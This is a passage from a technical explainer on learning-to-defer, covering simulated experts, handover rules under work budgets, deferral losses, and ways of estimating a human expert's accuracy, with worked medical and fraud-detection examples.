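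These twenty experts also err independently once the dialect is known, which makes a committee of them very reliable. The real workers who labelled the 1,471 tweets were right 77% of the time on average, and a majority vote among the ten or so who saw each tweet was right about 87% of the time. Ten independent workers with 77% accuracy would reach about 96.5% by majority vote. The shortfall suggests that the real workers tended to go wrong on the same tweets, or that the official labels of those tweets were open to dispute.

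### Low error on a chosen fraction

In *Regression Under Human Assistance*, De, Okati and colleagues (2019) worked on grading the severity of eye disease from photographs. They measured error as the squared difference between the grade given and the true grade. In one experiment, they set the human's error directly, without generating any grades, to 0.0001 on a chosen fraction of the images and to 0.1, 0.25 or 0.4 on the rest, depending on the dataset.

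As the system handed over more images, the overall error fell until no images that the human graded well were left, and then it rose, giving a U-shaped curve. Suppose that, out of 100 images, the human has an error of almost 0 on 40 and 0.4 on the other 60, while the machine has an error of 0.2 on all of them. The average error is 0.20 with no handovers, falls to 0.12 when the system hands over the 40 images the human grades well, and rises to 0.24 when it hands over all 100. The curve turns at 40 because we assumed that the human grades 40 images well.

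How closely human difficulty matches machine difficulty depends on which images make up the fraction, not on its size. If the machine's error were also 0 on those 40 images and 0.33 on the other 60, its average error would still be 0.20, but no handover would lower it.

For their main comparisons, De and colleagues simulated experts' grades in two random steps. The first sets the probability of each possible grade for an image, and the second picks a grade using those probabilities. In their example for a healthy eye on a five-point scale, the correct grade has an average probability of 43%. Among images with the same true grade, difficulty therefore varies at random, regardless of what the photograph shows.

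### The fraud analysts of FiFAR

Alves and colleagues wanted experts whose errors depend on many features of a case at once. FiFAR contains the decisions of 50 simulated fraud analysts on applications to open a bank account. The applications are synthetic too, but a program generated them from real, anonymised ones. An analyst can wrongly reject a legitimate application or wrongly accept a fraudulent one, and each error has its own formula:

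P(reject | legitimate) = σ(β₀ − αz)

P(accept | fraudulent) = σ(β₁ + αz)

z = (w·x + w_M M) / √(w·w + w_M²)

Here σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)), the same curve as in the Rasch model. The other symbols are:

- x, the features of the application as a list of numbers, and w, the analyst's weight for each feature. w·x is the weighted sum.
- M, the machine's fraud score m after rescaling. The machine flags applications that score above t = 0.051. M is (m − t)/(2t) up to that threshold and (m − t)/(2(1 − t)) above it, so it runs from −0.5 to 0.5 and is 0 at the threshold.
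- w_M, the analyst's weight for the machine's score.
- α, how strongly the details of a case affect the chance of error. If α is 0, only β₀ and β₁ matter, and we are back to the class-conditional model. If α is very large, nearly every error probability is close to 0 or 1.
- β₀ and β₁, the analyst's general tendency to make each kind of error.

The square root in z keeps the overall size of the weights from mattering, which leaves that job to α.

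A high z makes the analyst lenient, so they wrongly reject fewer cases but miss more frauds. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) uses the same formula with α around 4 and w_M around −2. The negative w_M makes the analyst stricter when the fraud score is high. Most features have a weight of 0, so that each analyst attends to a different handful.

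For example, an analyst might have α = 4, w_M = −2, β₀ = β₁ = −1 and two features that matter, with weights 2 and 1. The square root in the formula for z is then 3. For an application with feature values 0.2 and −0.3, w·x is 0.1. If the machine's score is 0.43, M is 0.20 and z is (0.1 − 0.4)/3, or −0.1. The chance of a wrongful rejection is σ(−1 + 0.4), or 35%. The table also includes the other kind of error and a version of the application that the machine scores as safe because of other features.

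| | Score 0.43 (machine flags it) | Score 0.01 (machine clears it) |
|---|---|---|
| z | −0.10 | 0.30 |
| Analyst rejects it, if legitimate | 35% | 10% |
| Analyst accepts it, if fraudulent | 20% | 55% |

The analyst errs on 35% of the legitimate applications that the machine wrongly flags and 55% of the fraudulent ones it wrongly clears. Where the machine is right, the analyst errs on 10% of legitimate applications and 20% of fraudulent ones. So w_M makes cases that are hard for the machine harder for the analyst too, which makes their errors coincide more often. With w_M at 0, the analyst's error rates would be 24% and 31% whatever the score. The feature weights have the opposite effect, since each analyst has strengths and weaknesses that the machine may not share.

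In the formula, an analyst's chance of either error can only rise steadily or fall steadily as a feature's value increases. A real analyst might do well on very small and very large values but struggle with those in between, which the formula can't represent. Alves and colleagues also warn that this restriction can exaggerate an analyst's bias against a group, such as older customers.

### Experts who change over time

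All these experts stay the same from the first case to the last. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) tests its method with both fixed and drifting experts. Cases arrive one at a time, and the experts' availability and accuracy can change, as they might for clinicians who work in shifts and get tired.

Their mathematical model treats the time as part of the case, so the same scan can be easy in the morning and hard in the evening. It doesn't assume any particular pattern of drift, or any link between which cases are hard for the expert and which are hard for the machine. After each case, the system gets feedback only on whether the party it chose was right. If it stopped consulting a tired expert, it would get no evidence that the expert had recovered, so it makes some of its choices at random.

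Under some technical assumptions, Dang and colleagues prove an upper bound on how far the system falls behind the best fixed linear rule. The bound on the total shortfall over T cases grows like T to the power 2/3, so with eight times as many cases, the bound on the average shortfall halves. This is reassuring only if some such rule does well. If experts drift so much that none does, the system can match the best one and still perform poorly.

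### When the simulator decides the result

Suppose a system hands a case to the expert exactly when the expert is more likely than the machine to be right, that is, when H(x) > M(x). Its gain in accuracy over the machine alone is the average of max(H(x) − M(x), 0) over all cases. This gain is positive if the expert is better than the machine on some cases, and zero otherwise.

In a simulation, the researchers choose H(x), the expert's accuracy on case x. If they make the expert accurate on cases where the machine does no better than chance, H(x) is higher than the machine's accuracy, M(x), on those cases. The best possible handover rule must then beat the machine, and this is known before the experiment is run. If the machine is better on some of the remaining cases, the best rule also beats the expert, so complementarity is guaranteed.

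Suppose Keswani and colleagues had made both experts in the three-cluster example perfect on the orange points, which the machine already gets right, and left them guessing on the blue and green ones. The machine and both experts would each still be right 67% of the time, but no handover rule could do better than 67%. In the actual design, the best rule reaches 100%. The 33-point gain comes entirely from where the researchers put the experts' knowledge.

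In the 2024 study, Alves and colleagues explicitly make a similar assumption, that people and machines each do better in separate regions of the data. They also set the analysts' average cost of errors around the machine's, because with much worse analysts "there could be no benefit to having humans". These choices are reasonable for testing an assignment method, but they mean that the study's 8.4% average reduction in cost, compared with rival methods, is not evidence that real fraud analysts complement a real machine.

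A simulator can also be biased against handover. Some researchers train a second program to simulate the expert. Alves and colleagues chose not to do this in FiFAR because a program that uses the same learning method and mostly the same features as the machine may match its predictions too often.

### What simulation is good for

One reply is that these simulations are meant to test whether an algorithm can find a pattern the researchers know is there, not to show what people are like. The guarantee above covers only the best possible rule, and a trained system may fall well short of it.

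I think this reply is right, as far as it goes.

 

Because H(x) is known, researchers can check every handover. Mozannar and Sontag found that their implementation of an earlier training method never handed over any images, even though the expert was perfect on some classes. With real experts, it would have been harder to tell whether this was a fault or the right choice. Mozannar and Sontag could also measure how much data each method needs. With 2,000 training images and an expert who knew five classes, their system scored 70%, while the rival that estimated confidences separately scored 62%.

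A simulation can't show that real experts have the pattern, or that the method that best finds it in simulation will also be best with real experts. FiFAR illustrates the second problem. Alves and colleagues compared two ways of sharing out the cases that the machine passes on. One assigns them to analysts at random. The other predicts each analyst's errors and assigns cases to keep the weighted total of errors low, counting a missed fraud as 1 and a wrongful rejection as about 1/19. They tried both on four groups of analysts: a standard group, one that relies on fewer features, one that leans heavily on the machine's score, and one that is more biased against older customers. The table gives the weighted total for each, averaged over four workload settings. The machine alone has a total of 918.

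| Simulated analysts | Random assignment | Assignment by predicted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 738 | 780 |
| Fewer features | 759 | 742 |
| Lean on the machine's score | 815 | 796 |
| More biased | 724 | 699 |

Predicting the analysts' errors worsened results with the standard group and improved them with the other three. Alves and colleagues suggest that those three are simpler to model. Testing only one group would have led to a confident conclusion about which method is better, but that conclusion would have depended on the group.

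Real answers can also be much harder to learn from than simulated ones. On the real tweet labels, the system built by Keswani and colleagues raised accuracy from 78% for the machine alone to 85%. But when they limited the number of people consulted, the system needed a committee of about 60 of the 170 workers to match the machine, whereas five of the twenty simulated experts had been enough to beat it. Keswani and colleagues think part of the gap may come from having too few answers per worker.

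### What a paper should report about its simulator

A paper should at least report the rule that generates the simulated expert's answers, with all its parameters. It should also report the accuracy of the expert and the machine on the same groups of cases, for instance at each level of the machine's confidence. The clinic's table of easy and hard scans does this, and it shows that expert B does well on the scans where the machine does poorly. If there are several experts, the paper should say whether their errors are independent for a given case. If the researchers weakened the machine, the paper should give the accuracy that a normal one would reach.

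A paper should also report the score of the best possible rule, which is easy to compute when H(x) and M(x) are known. In the clinic with expert B, the machine alone gets 924 scans right and the best rule gets 974. The simulator therefore makes 50 extra correct answers possible. A trained system that gets 960 scans right achieves 36 of them, and only those 36 can be attributed to the algorithm.

The most useful addition would be a second simulated expert with the same average accuracy but the opposite pattern of errors. For expert B, this would be expert A, to whom a method should hand over no scans. If a method does well with B but still sends scans to A, it has learned to hand over cases but not to recognize when it should keep them. Where experts' real answers exist, even for a few hundred cases, researchers should test on those too. Alves and colleagues say that researchers should prefer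 real predictions whenever they can get them.

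## Which cases to hand over

A handover system has to decide who gets a case before anyone can check either party's answer. The best it can do is to hand over case x when H(x), the person's chance of being right, is higher than M(x), the machine's. The proof is short. Let π(x) be 1 if the system hands the case over and 0 if it keeps it. The chance of a right answer is then

(1 − π(x)) × M(x) + π(x) × H(x) = M(x) + π(x) × (H(x) − M(x)).

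The choice of π(x) doesn't affect the first term. The second term is H(x) − M(x) if the case is handed over and 0 otherwise, so handing over improves accuracy exactly when H(x) > M(x). Without a limit on human work, the choice on one case doesn't constrain the others, so making the better choice on each case gives the highest overall accuracy.

If the doctor has information that the system lacks, H(x) is the doctor's accuracy averaged over all the cases that look the same to the system.

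### A limit on human work

A hospital may not have enough doctors to read every scan on which a doctor would do better. Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, prove what the best rule is when people can decide at most a fixed share of cases. The system ranks cases by H(x) − M(x) and hands them over from the top until it runs out of either budget or positive differences. In other words, it hands over x when

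H(x) − M(x) > t,

where t is 0 if the budget is large enough, and otherwise just high enough to stay within it. A swap shows why. If the system has handed over a case with a difference of 5 percentage points and kept one with a difference of 15, exchanging the two takes no extra human work and adds 0.1 right answers on average.

Suppose the clinic's 200 hard scans consist of 100 blurred ones and 100 that show a rare condition. The machine is right on 60% of the blurred scans and 80% of the rare-condition scans, and a new expert is right on 65% and 95%. The expert has time for 100 scans. If the clinic hands over the scans that the machine is least sure of, the expert gets the blurred ones and the team gains 5 right answers. If it ranks scans by the difference between the expert's accuracy and the machine's, the expert gets the rare-condition scans and the team gains 15. Having the expert read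 the blurred scans as well would add only 0.05 right answers per scan, which may be less than each reading costs.

Okati and colleagues also warn against replacing individual experts with their average opinion. If the true severity of an eye disease is grade 3 and two doctors grade it 2 and 4, their average is right, but whichever doctor gets the photograph will be off by one grade. The system needs the experts' average error, which depends on how much they disagree.

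### "The machine is unsure, so a person should decide"

The common argument for handing a case to a person when the machine is unsure assumes that the person does better than the machine on such cases. The machine being unsure means only that M(x), its accuracy on case x, is low, while the argument needs H(x), the person's accuracy, to be higher than M(x). Chow's rule for refusing to answer avoids the need for this assumption only because it assigns the same loss to every refusal.

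In the 1,000-case example, expert A is less accurate than the machine on both easy and hard scans, so A should get none. But suppose a regulation requires A to decide 200 of the 1,000. The machine alone would be right on 92.4%.

| Scans that A decides | Change in right answers | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 200 easy ones | −6 | 91.8% |
| 200 at random | −11 | 91.3% |
| 200 hard ones | −30 | 89.4% |

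Accuracy suffers least when A is given the scans the machine is most confident about. Giving A the scans it is least sure about is worse than choosing scans at random.

Ranking cases by the machine's doubt gives the right order only if the person's accuracy falls less than the machine's from easier cases to harder ones. Between the easy and the hard scans, the machine's accuracy falls by 28 points and A's by 40, so the ranking is backwards. For an expert whose accuracy fell from 95% to 75%, the ranking would be right, and handing over the hard scans would raise accuracy. The ranking would also be right for an expert whose accuracy fell from 80% to 60%, but that expert would still do worse than the machine on the hard scans.

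Handing cases to a second model instead of a person has raised accuracy in some tests and lowered it in others. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026), the small model was right on 92.7% of 1,218 prompts and a second model on 87.5%. Handing over the tenth of the prompts that the small model was least confident about raised accuracy to 93.4%, or about eight more correct answers, which could be chance. Handing over half lowered accuracy to 87.7%. With another version of the small model, handing over a tenth lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 92.9%.

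*System Switch* (2026) tested fast models that choose commands in a game. For one of them, handing the decisions it was unsure about to a weaker model worked better than handing over decisions chosen at random, but never better than handing over none.

### A loss that learns the comparison

To apply the rule, Mozannar and Sontag train one network to compare H(x) and M(x), instead of estimating each separately. They need the correct label and the expert's answer for each training case, but not a rating of how hard the case was.

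For a task with K possible labels, the network has K + 1 outputs, which are positive and add up to 1. The extra output means "hand over". At the end of training, the network hands a case over if that output is the largest. Training adjusts the network to reduce

loss = −log q(y) − c × log q(hand over),

where q(y) is the output for the correct label, and c is 1 if the expert was right and 0 if not. The first term rewards the network for choosing the correct label. The second rewards it for handing over, but only on cases that the expert got right. The team's number of errors would be a more direct target, but it changes in jumps, and this kind of training works by small adjustments to a smooth quantity.

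To see what the network learns, take many cases that look like x. Suppose label y is correct with probability p(y), and the expert is right with probability H(x). The average loss gives each label's output a weight of p(y) and the "hand over" output a weight of H(x). The weights add up to 1 + H(x). A loss of this form is smallest when the outputs are proportional to their weights, so

q(y) = p(y) / (1 + H(x)) and q(hand over) = H(x) / (1 + H(x)).

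The machine would choose the most probable label, whose probability is M(x). Its output is therefore M(x) / (1 + H(x)). The denominators are the same, so the "hand over" output is the largest exactly when H(x) is higher than M(x). On a hard scan to which the machine gives a 70% chance of a tumour, the ideal outputs are:

| Output | With expert A | With expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour | 45.2% | 35.9% |
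| No tumour | 19.4% | 15.4% |
| Hand over | 35.5% | 48.7% |

The network gives the scan to B but not to A. Mozannar and Sontag prove that this works in general, given unlimited data and a flexible enough network. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) still uses a loss of the same form.

The network estimates difficulty indirectly. Dividing the "hand over" output by the sum of the others gives H(x), which for A is 35.5/64.5, or 55%. However, a trained network can give "hand over" more than half of the total, which would imply that the expert is right more than 100% of the time. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) avoids this by estimating the label probabilities and each expert's accuracy on separate scales and comparing them.

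### A machine that specialises

Training everything together also lets the machine focus on cases the expert doesn't already handle well. Suppose a simple machine can learn to read scans from either an old scanner or a new one, but not both, and the expert reads the old scanner's images perfectly. A machine trained on all the scans without accounting for the expert will be mediocre on both kinds, and estimating its confidence accurately won't fix that. A machine trained to account for the expert can concentrate on the new scanner.

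Okati and colleagues measured this effect in an artificial number-prediction task with 72 data points. The average squared error was 0.0053 when the machine worked alone and 0.0020 with the best handover rule. Retraining the machine for the cases it kept, and updating the rule to match, reduced the error to 0.0009. But the retrained machine with the old rule had an error of 0.0031, because the old rule left it with cases it was no longer trained to handle. A hospital that retrains its machine should therefore also revise its handover rule.

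Mozannar and Sontag encourage specialisation with a setting, α, that reduces the weight of the loss's first term on cases the expert gets right. In 200 trials on artificial data, with a machine too simple to learn everything, setting α to 0 beat separate confidence estimates by an average of 6.4 percentage points. When α was 1, which gives the original loss, the two methods performed about the same.

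However, changing α also changes the comparison. If α is 0 and the expert is equally accurate whatever the true answer, a flexible network hands over a case when H(x) is higher than M(x) × (1 − H(x)). For A on a hard scan, H(x) is 55% and M(x) × (1 − H(x)) is 31.5%, so the network hands the scan to A. It also hands over every easy scan, so the team's accuracy falls to A's own 87%. Mozannar and Sontag recommend tuning α like any other training setting, and a check on held-out cases would probably catch a failure this large.

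Methods are also hard to compare when they hand over different numbers of cases. In their test on everyday photographs with real crowdworkers' labels, their system was more accurate overall than the one with separate confidence estimates, but it also handed more images to people. It kept 52% of the images and got 99.2% of those right, while the other system kept 79% and got 96.1% right. A comparison with equal numbers of handovers would be fairer.

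Okati and colleagues fix the maximum share of cases handed to people, and their method made the fewest errors on both of their real datasets, one of tweets and one of galaxy pictures. Errors were lowest when people could decide up to 80% of the tweets and 60% of the galaxies. These results probably make people look more accurate than they are. The "correct" label was whatever most of the human labellers had chosen, and the simulated person's answers came from the same labellers, so the data could not reveal cases that most of them got wrong.

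Learned handover can also be unstable. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) studied glaucoma detection from photographs of the eye. Slight changes in the assumed penalty for a handover greatly changed how many images the system handed over. One model learned to hand over mainly images that showed the disease, regardless of how accurately it classified them.

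### The eye-scan study in detail

Raghu and colleagues instead estimated the two error rates separately. Doctors had graded each photograph from 1 (no diabetic retinopathy) to 5. The study reduced these grades to two categories, with grade 3 or above meaning that the patient needed to see a specialist immediately.

The human error rate for a photograph was the share of individual doctors who disagreed with the panel. If two of the six doctors who graded a photograph disagreed with the panel, the error rate was 33%. This rate equals one minus H(x) when H(x) means the probability that a random doctor from the pool agrees with the panel.

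The machine's error rate was harder to define, because the machine gave each photograph one fixed score and the scores were poorly calibrated. Raghu and colleagues therefore used only the order of the scores. They picked one doctor's grade at random for each photograph and counted how many of these grades called for a referral. The machine then referred the same number of patients, starting with the highest score. They repeated this 2,000 times, and the machine's error rate for a photograph was the share of repetitions in which it was wrong. A photograph whose score is far from the cut-off for referral gets an error rate of 0% or 100%, and only those near the cut-off fall in between. The error rate therefore mostly measures how much the decision depends on the exact cut-off, rather than how often the machine fails on similar photographs.

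The finding that doctors did better than the algorithm on about 5% of the photographs depends on these definitions. A working system can't use them directly because both require the panel's answer. Raghu and colleagues therefore trained two small networks to predict the error rates from the image. They trained the one for human error on disagreement between doctors, splitting each photograph's grades into two halves and checking whether both halves led to the same decision. If every doctor misread a photograph in the same way, there would be no disagreement, and the photograph would count as easy.

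Even so, the split based on these predictions reached an error rate of about 3.5%, below the algorithm's 4%. Ranking the photographs by the true difference in error rates did much better. That result is an upper limit on how well a split could do, and it is probably too optimistic, because the same doctors' grades helped both to set the ranking and to score the outcome.

Part of the improvement to 3.5% came from extra readings, which can also change which cases are worth handing over. Suppose each doctor errs on 20% of some type of photograph and the machine on 15%. With one reading per photograph, the machine should handle them. If three doctors vote and their errors are independent, the majority errs on only 10.4%, and the photographs should go to the doctors. If the doctors tend to make the same errors, the improvement would be smaller. When two readings disagreed, Raghu and colleagues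 counted the result as "no referral", so adding a second reading could remove false alarms but also add missed cases.

Raghu and colleagues also looked for photographs that the algorithm could safely handle alone. When they ranked the photographs by the algorithm's own uncertainty, it made no errors on the most certain 35%. Ranking by the predicted difference between human and algorithm error raised the error-free share to 44%. Even a hospital that considers an algorithm's error ten times as bad as a doctor's could automate such a group, because the extra weight makes no difference when there are no errors.

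But a machine that makes no errors on a sample may still make some in future. If it is right on all of 500 photographs, its true error rate could still be about 0.6%. The error-free share was also sensitive to a few errors in a second set of photographs, which had no panel and used half of each photograph's grades as the ground truth. In that set, errors on two photographs in one of three training runs cut the average error-free share from 24% to 10%. The second set did support the main finding, since doctors did better than the machine on about 10% of the photographs.

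### Why confidence alone can't choose

A hospital cannot safely replace this estimation by asking both parties how confident they are and following the more confident one, even if both are calibrated. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025) prove this in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*. In the following example, built with the method from their proof, a doctor and a machine each state the probability that a scan shows disease.

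| Scans | Truth | Doctor's forecast | Machine's forecast | Who is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Disease | 60% | 20% | Doctor only |
| 2 | Healthy | 60% | 0% | Machine only |
| 12 | Healthy | 0% | 20% | Both |
| 3 | Disease | 20% | 60% | Machine only |
| 2 | Healthy | 0% | 60% | Doctor only |
| 12 | Healthy | 20% | 0% | Both |

Both are perfectly calibrated. For instance, the doctor says 60% on five scans, and three of them show disease. Each is right on 29 of the 34 scans. But when one forecast is 60% and the other is 20%, the 20% forecast is more confident and wrong, so following the more confident forecast gets only 28 right, fewer than either gets alone. Averaging the two forecasts also gets 28 right.

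The theorem covers every fixed rule that turns calibrated forecasts into a yes or no. If a hospital wants a guarantee that its rule will never be less accurate than the worse of the doctor and the machine, the rule must always follow the same one, with one exception. The proof constructs counterexamples. If a rule sometimes overrules the doctor, there is a set of cases in which doing so is a mistake, and the same is true for the machine. On the two sets combined, the rule is less accurate than either the doctor or the machine.

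The exception is a forecast of exactly 0% or 100%. A calibrated party who gives either forecast is always right, so following them is safe whatever the other party thinks. This would allow a system in which the machine decides everything and the doctor steps in only to correct obvious errors. A forecast of 95% is not enough, because it is correct only on average across the cases that get it and may be far off on those where the other party disagrees. The doctor would also have to be right every time they were certain, which is hard on cases that mislead people.

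Peng and colleagues show that bad collections of cases exist but don't estimate how common they are. Their result applies to questions with two possible answers, scored by the number answered correctly. If forecasts are scored by squared error instead, averaging the parties' forecasts never does worse than the worse party.

It also doesn't contradict the rule at the start of this section, because H(x) is not the doctor's stated confidence. In the table, the machine gives 20% on 15 scans and is right on 12 of them, while the doctor is right on all 15. A hospital with past records of both parties' answers could discover this and hand those scans to the doctor. The doctor is right on only two of the five scans where the machine gives 60%, so the machine should keep those, even though its predictions there are less confident. This rule gets 32 of the 34 scans right. Peng and colleagues point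 out that, unless the parties' errors are independent, this kind of joint record is what separates successful ways of combining forecasts from the ones their theorem rules out.

### Choosing or combining

On the same records, a rule that used both forecasts would get all 34 scans right instead of 32, because disease is present exactly when one forecast is 60% and the other is 20%. Handover misses two scans because it discards the machine's forecast once the doctor has the case, and doesn't collect the doctor's forecast for the other cases.

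Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *To Ask or Not to Ask*, make this a general objection to handover. They imagine a task in which two yes-or-no facts together determine which of four answers is correct. The machine receives one fact, such as a test result, and the doctor learns the other from talking to the patient. Either fact alone narrows the answers to two, so the machine and the doctor are each right half the time. No handover rule that uses only the machine's fact can do better than 50%, while a program that receives both facts is always right.

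Their alternative, "learning to ask", trains a second model that uses both the case and the expert's input. The best rule for when to ask is the budget rule of Okati and colleagues with this second model's accuracy in place of H(x). The system asks about the cases where the expert's input is expected to improve the prediction most.

How much this improves on handover depends on what the expert is asked for. If a question has two answers and the expert gives only a yes or no, the system can ignore the expert, follow the expert or do the opposite for any given x. Doing the opposite makes sense only on cases where the expert is reliably wrong. On other cases, the system's best accuracy is the higher of M(x) and H(x), which handover already achieves. In the 34-scan example, the two extra scans come from the difference between a doctor who says 20% and one who says 0%, both of whom would say "no"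 if asked for only a yes or no.

The experiments fit this. Pugnana and colleagues used about 4,400 chest X-rays, each read by at least three doctors, and tested predictions of whether the patient was healthy. When the expert's input was only a simulated yes or no, learning to ask did about as well as handover, and both barely beat the expert. When the input was the share of doctors who had reported each of four conditions, learning to ask improved accuracy by up to about 5%. But that input summarises several doctors' opinions, while the handover system got a single answer, so part of the gain probably came from consulting more people. Learning to ask also beat both the expert and the machine only when it asked about at least 95% of the X-rays, which would save very little work.

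Combining human and AI answers helps only if their errors also differ enough. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) proves, for the setting it analyses, that no way of combining the answers beats the better of the two if the correlation between their errors is above a critical level. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives similar conditions and finds that current models don't meet them on a range of forecasting benchmarks. Prompting the models to make errors different from people's had little effect.

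### When knowing more changes nothing

Some audits of human-AI systems look for residual expertise, meaning information in the person's judgment that the machine lacks. In *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) prove that finding such information isn't sufficient reason to keep consulting the person, because it may never change what the hospital does.

Suppose a machine estimates that a patient has a 30% chance of disease. A doctor who is right 80% of the time, on both diseased and healthy patients, then reads the scan. If the doctor reports disease, the chance rises to 63%, and if not, it falls to 10%. Whether either answer changes the decision depends on how harmful a missed disease is compared with a false alarm.

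| Costs of error | Treat if the chance is above | Machine alone (30%) | Doctor reports disease (63%) | Doctor reports no disease (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | Don't treat | Treat | Don't treat |
| A missed disease costs five times as much | 17% | Treat | Treat | Don't treat |
| A false alarm costs five times as much | 83% | Don't treat | Don't treat | Don't treat |

The doctor knows just as much in all three rows, but in the last one there is no reason to ask.

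Shah and colleagues define boundary regret as what the hospital would lose by sticking to the machine's decision after hearing the person's answer. They prove that the value of consulting the person equals the average boundary regret over the answers the person might give. This value is positive only if at least one possible answer would make a different action better. They checked the proofs by computer, and describe the equation as a form of a classical result about the value of information. With two answers and equal costs, the equation agrees with the handover rule. In the first row of the table, the machine is right 70% of the time and the doctor 80%, so consulting the doctor is worth 10 points.

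They then tested the idea on 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had each checked for five conditions, which gave 25 pairings of reader and condition. When missed diseases and false alarms counted equally, consulting the reader tended to be most valuable on the X-rays where the reader most improved the machine's predictions, with an average correlation of 0.48. The correlation was −0.05 when missed diseases counted five times as much as false alarms. When false alarms counted five times as much as missed diseases, consulting the reader had no estimated value in 18 of the 25 pairings. Even among the tenth of X-rays on which reader and machine disagreed most, consulting the reader would have changed nothing in 97% of cases.

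Shah and colleagues also compared ways of choosing which 10% of the X-rays a radiologist should review. With equal costs, the average gains in accuracy were:

| How the system chose X-rays | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Estimated boundary regret | 8.8 |
| The machine's uncertainty | 7.4 |
| Residual expertise | 4.6 |
| At random | 3.9 |
| A learned handover classifier | 2.9 |

Boundary regret beat the machine's uncertainty in 24 of the 25 pairings. The learned classifier, inspired by Mozannar and Sontag's method, did worse than random choice. A second version based on decision trees came closer to boundary regret but still did worse.

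These gains are unusually large because the machine was weak. Reviewing a random 10% of X-rays added 3.9 points, or about 0.39 right answers per review, so the machine alone can have been right on at most about 61% of the X-rays. Readers were so much better than this machine that its uncertainty was bound to be a fairly good guide to which X-rays they should review. With a stronger machine, the choice of cases would matter more and the possible gain would be smaller. When false alarms counted five times as heavily, review could add almost nothing under any method, because the readers' answers hardly ever changed the decision.

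## Estimating an expert's accuracy on a given case

A handover rule compares M(x), the machine's chance of being right on a case, with H(x), the expert's. To measure H(x) for one scan, a hospital would need many radiologists to read that scan separately, without the machine's answer, and a ground truth that did not come from any of them. Almost no hospital has this, so hospitals have to estimate H(x) from whatever records they keep. The estimate can be so far off that the rule gives the scan to whichever of the two is less likely to be right on it.

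### What different records can show

Collab-CXR, a public dataset from an experiment with chest X-rays, comes fairly close to the ideal. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, analysed 227 radiologists' assessments of X-rays from 324 patients. On average, about 26 radiologists assessed each patient without AI.

Ordinary hospital records contain much less information. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs, from a hospital system where 389 radiologists signed the reports. Each signed report gives only one radiologist's conclusion. After the hospitals installed an AI tool, radiologists could also see its alerts, so the later reports can't show how they would have done without it.

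A handover system collects even less, because it gets an expert's answer only on the cases it hands over. The table shows what the hospital can learn from each kind of record if it also knows the right answers.

| Expert answers available | What they can show | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Many experts on every case | The pool's accuracy on each case | Whether an expert would repeat their own answer |
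| Two experts on every case | How much difficulty varies overall | Which cases are the hard ones |
| One expert on each case | Average accuracy on each type of case | How much difficulty varies within a type |
| An expert on handed-over cases only | Average accuracy on those cases | Accuracy on the cases the machine kept |

Two experts like A misread the same scan more often than they would if their errors were independent. The excess, 2.56 percentage points, is the variance of their difficulty function. The clinic can calculate this variance from two readings per scan, without knowing how hard any particular scan is.

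We can't estimate an expert's accuracy on a given scan from one reading per scan. Suppose radiologists misread 20% of the scans from an old machine. Each scan may have a 20% chance of being misread, or every radiologist may misread the same fifth of them, and the records would look the same. This often doesn't matter for deciding whether to hand a case to the expert, because a system that can't tell the scans apart has to treat them alike. Mozannar and Sontag's training method needs only one expert answer per case.

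Who read which scan matters, because if consultants get the hardest scans, their records will understate their skill. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to avoid this problem by estimating skill from the nearly random assignment of patients to radiologists. *Docs are ROCs* (2020) instead models the differences between readers, and recovers the average performance of doctors who each read a different set of mammograms. Neither approach estimates accuracy on a single case.

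### When expert answers exist only for handed-over cases

Suppose an expert is right on 80% of the hard scans and the machine on 70%. The clinic gives the expert five hard scans, and continues only if they get more than 70% right. The expert has a 26% chance of getting at least two of the five wrong, in which case the clinic stops handing scans over and never learns that the expert was more accurate than the machine. If the clinic instead overestimates an expert, it keeps giving them scans, and the results correct the estimate.

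Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, analyse the same problem for the machine's accuracy. Their system finds out whether the machine was right only when an expert reviews the case. If its early estimate of the machine's accuracy is too high, it stops sending cases for the reviews that would correct the estimate. Their algorithm therefore uses the lowest accuracy that is reasonably consistent with the reviews so far, so it hands over more cases when it has little evidence. Over T cases, the total loss from having to learn the machine's accuracy grows like log T if the accuracy at each level of confidence is clearly above or below the point where a handover becomes worthwhile. In the worst case, it grows roughly like √T.

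Saketos and colleagues assume that experts are always right, so their system does not need to learn H(x). By the same reasoning, a system working with a fallible expert should start with the optimistic assumption that the expert is as accurate as the record allows, and keep sending cases to the expert until the evidence rules this out.

A simpler solution is to also give the expert a random sample of the cases the machine would normally handle. Suppose the clinic sends expert A all 200 hard scans and a random tenth of the 800 easy ones. A correctly reads 110 of the hard scans and 76 of the 80 easy ones, which is 66% of the total. Each easy scan in the sample represents ten, so the clinic should count it ten times. That gives 110 + 760 = 870 right answers out of 1,000, which is A's true average of 87%. Since A is slightly worse than the machine on easy scans, sending A the sample leads to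 about two extra errors.

*Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) uses this weighting to train a handover system with fewer expert answers. For each training case, the algorithm picks one expert at random and then decides, with a known probability, whether to ask them. The probability is higher when the handover rules still under consideration differ more in how they would use that expert on that case. The method matched the accuracy of standard training with fewer than 40% of the expert answers. It still needs the correct label for every training case.

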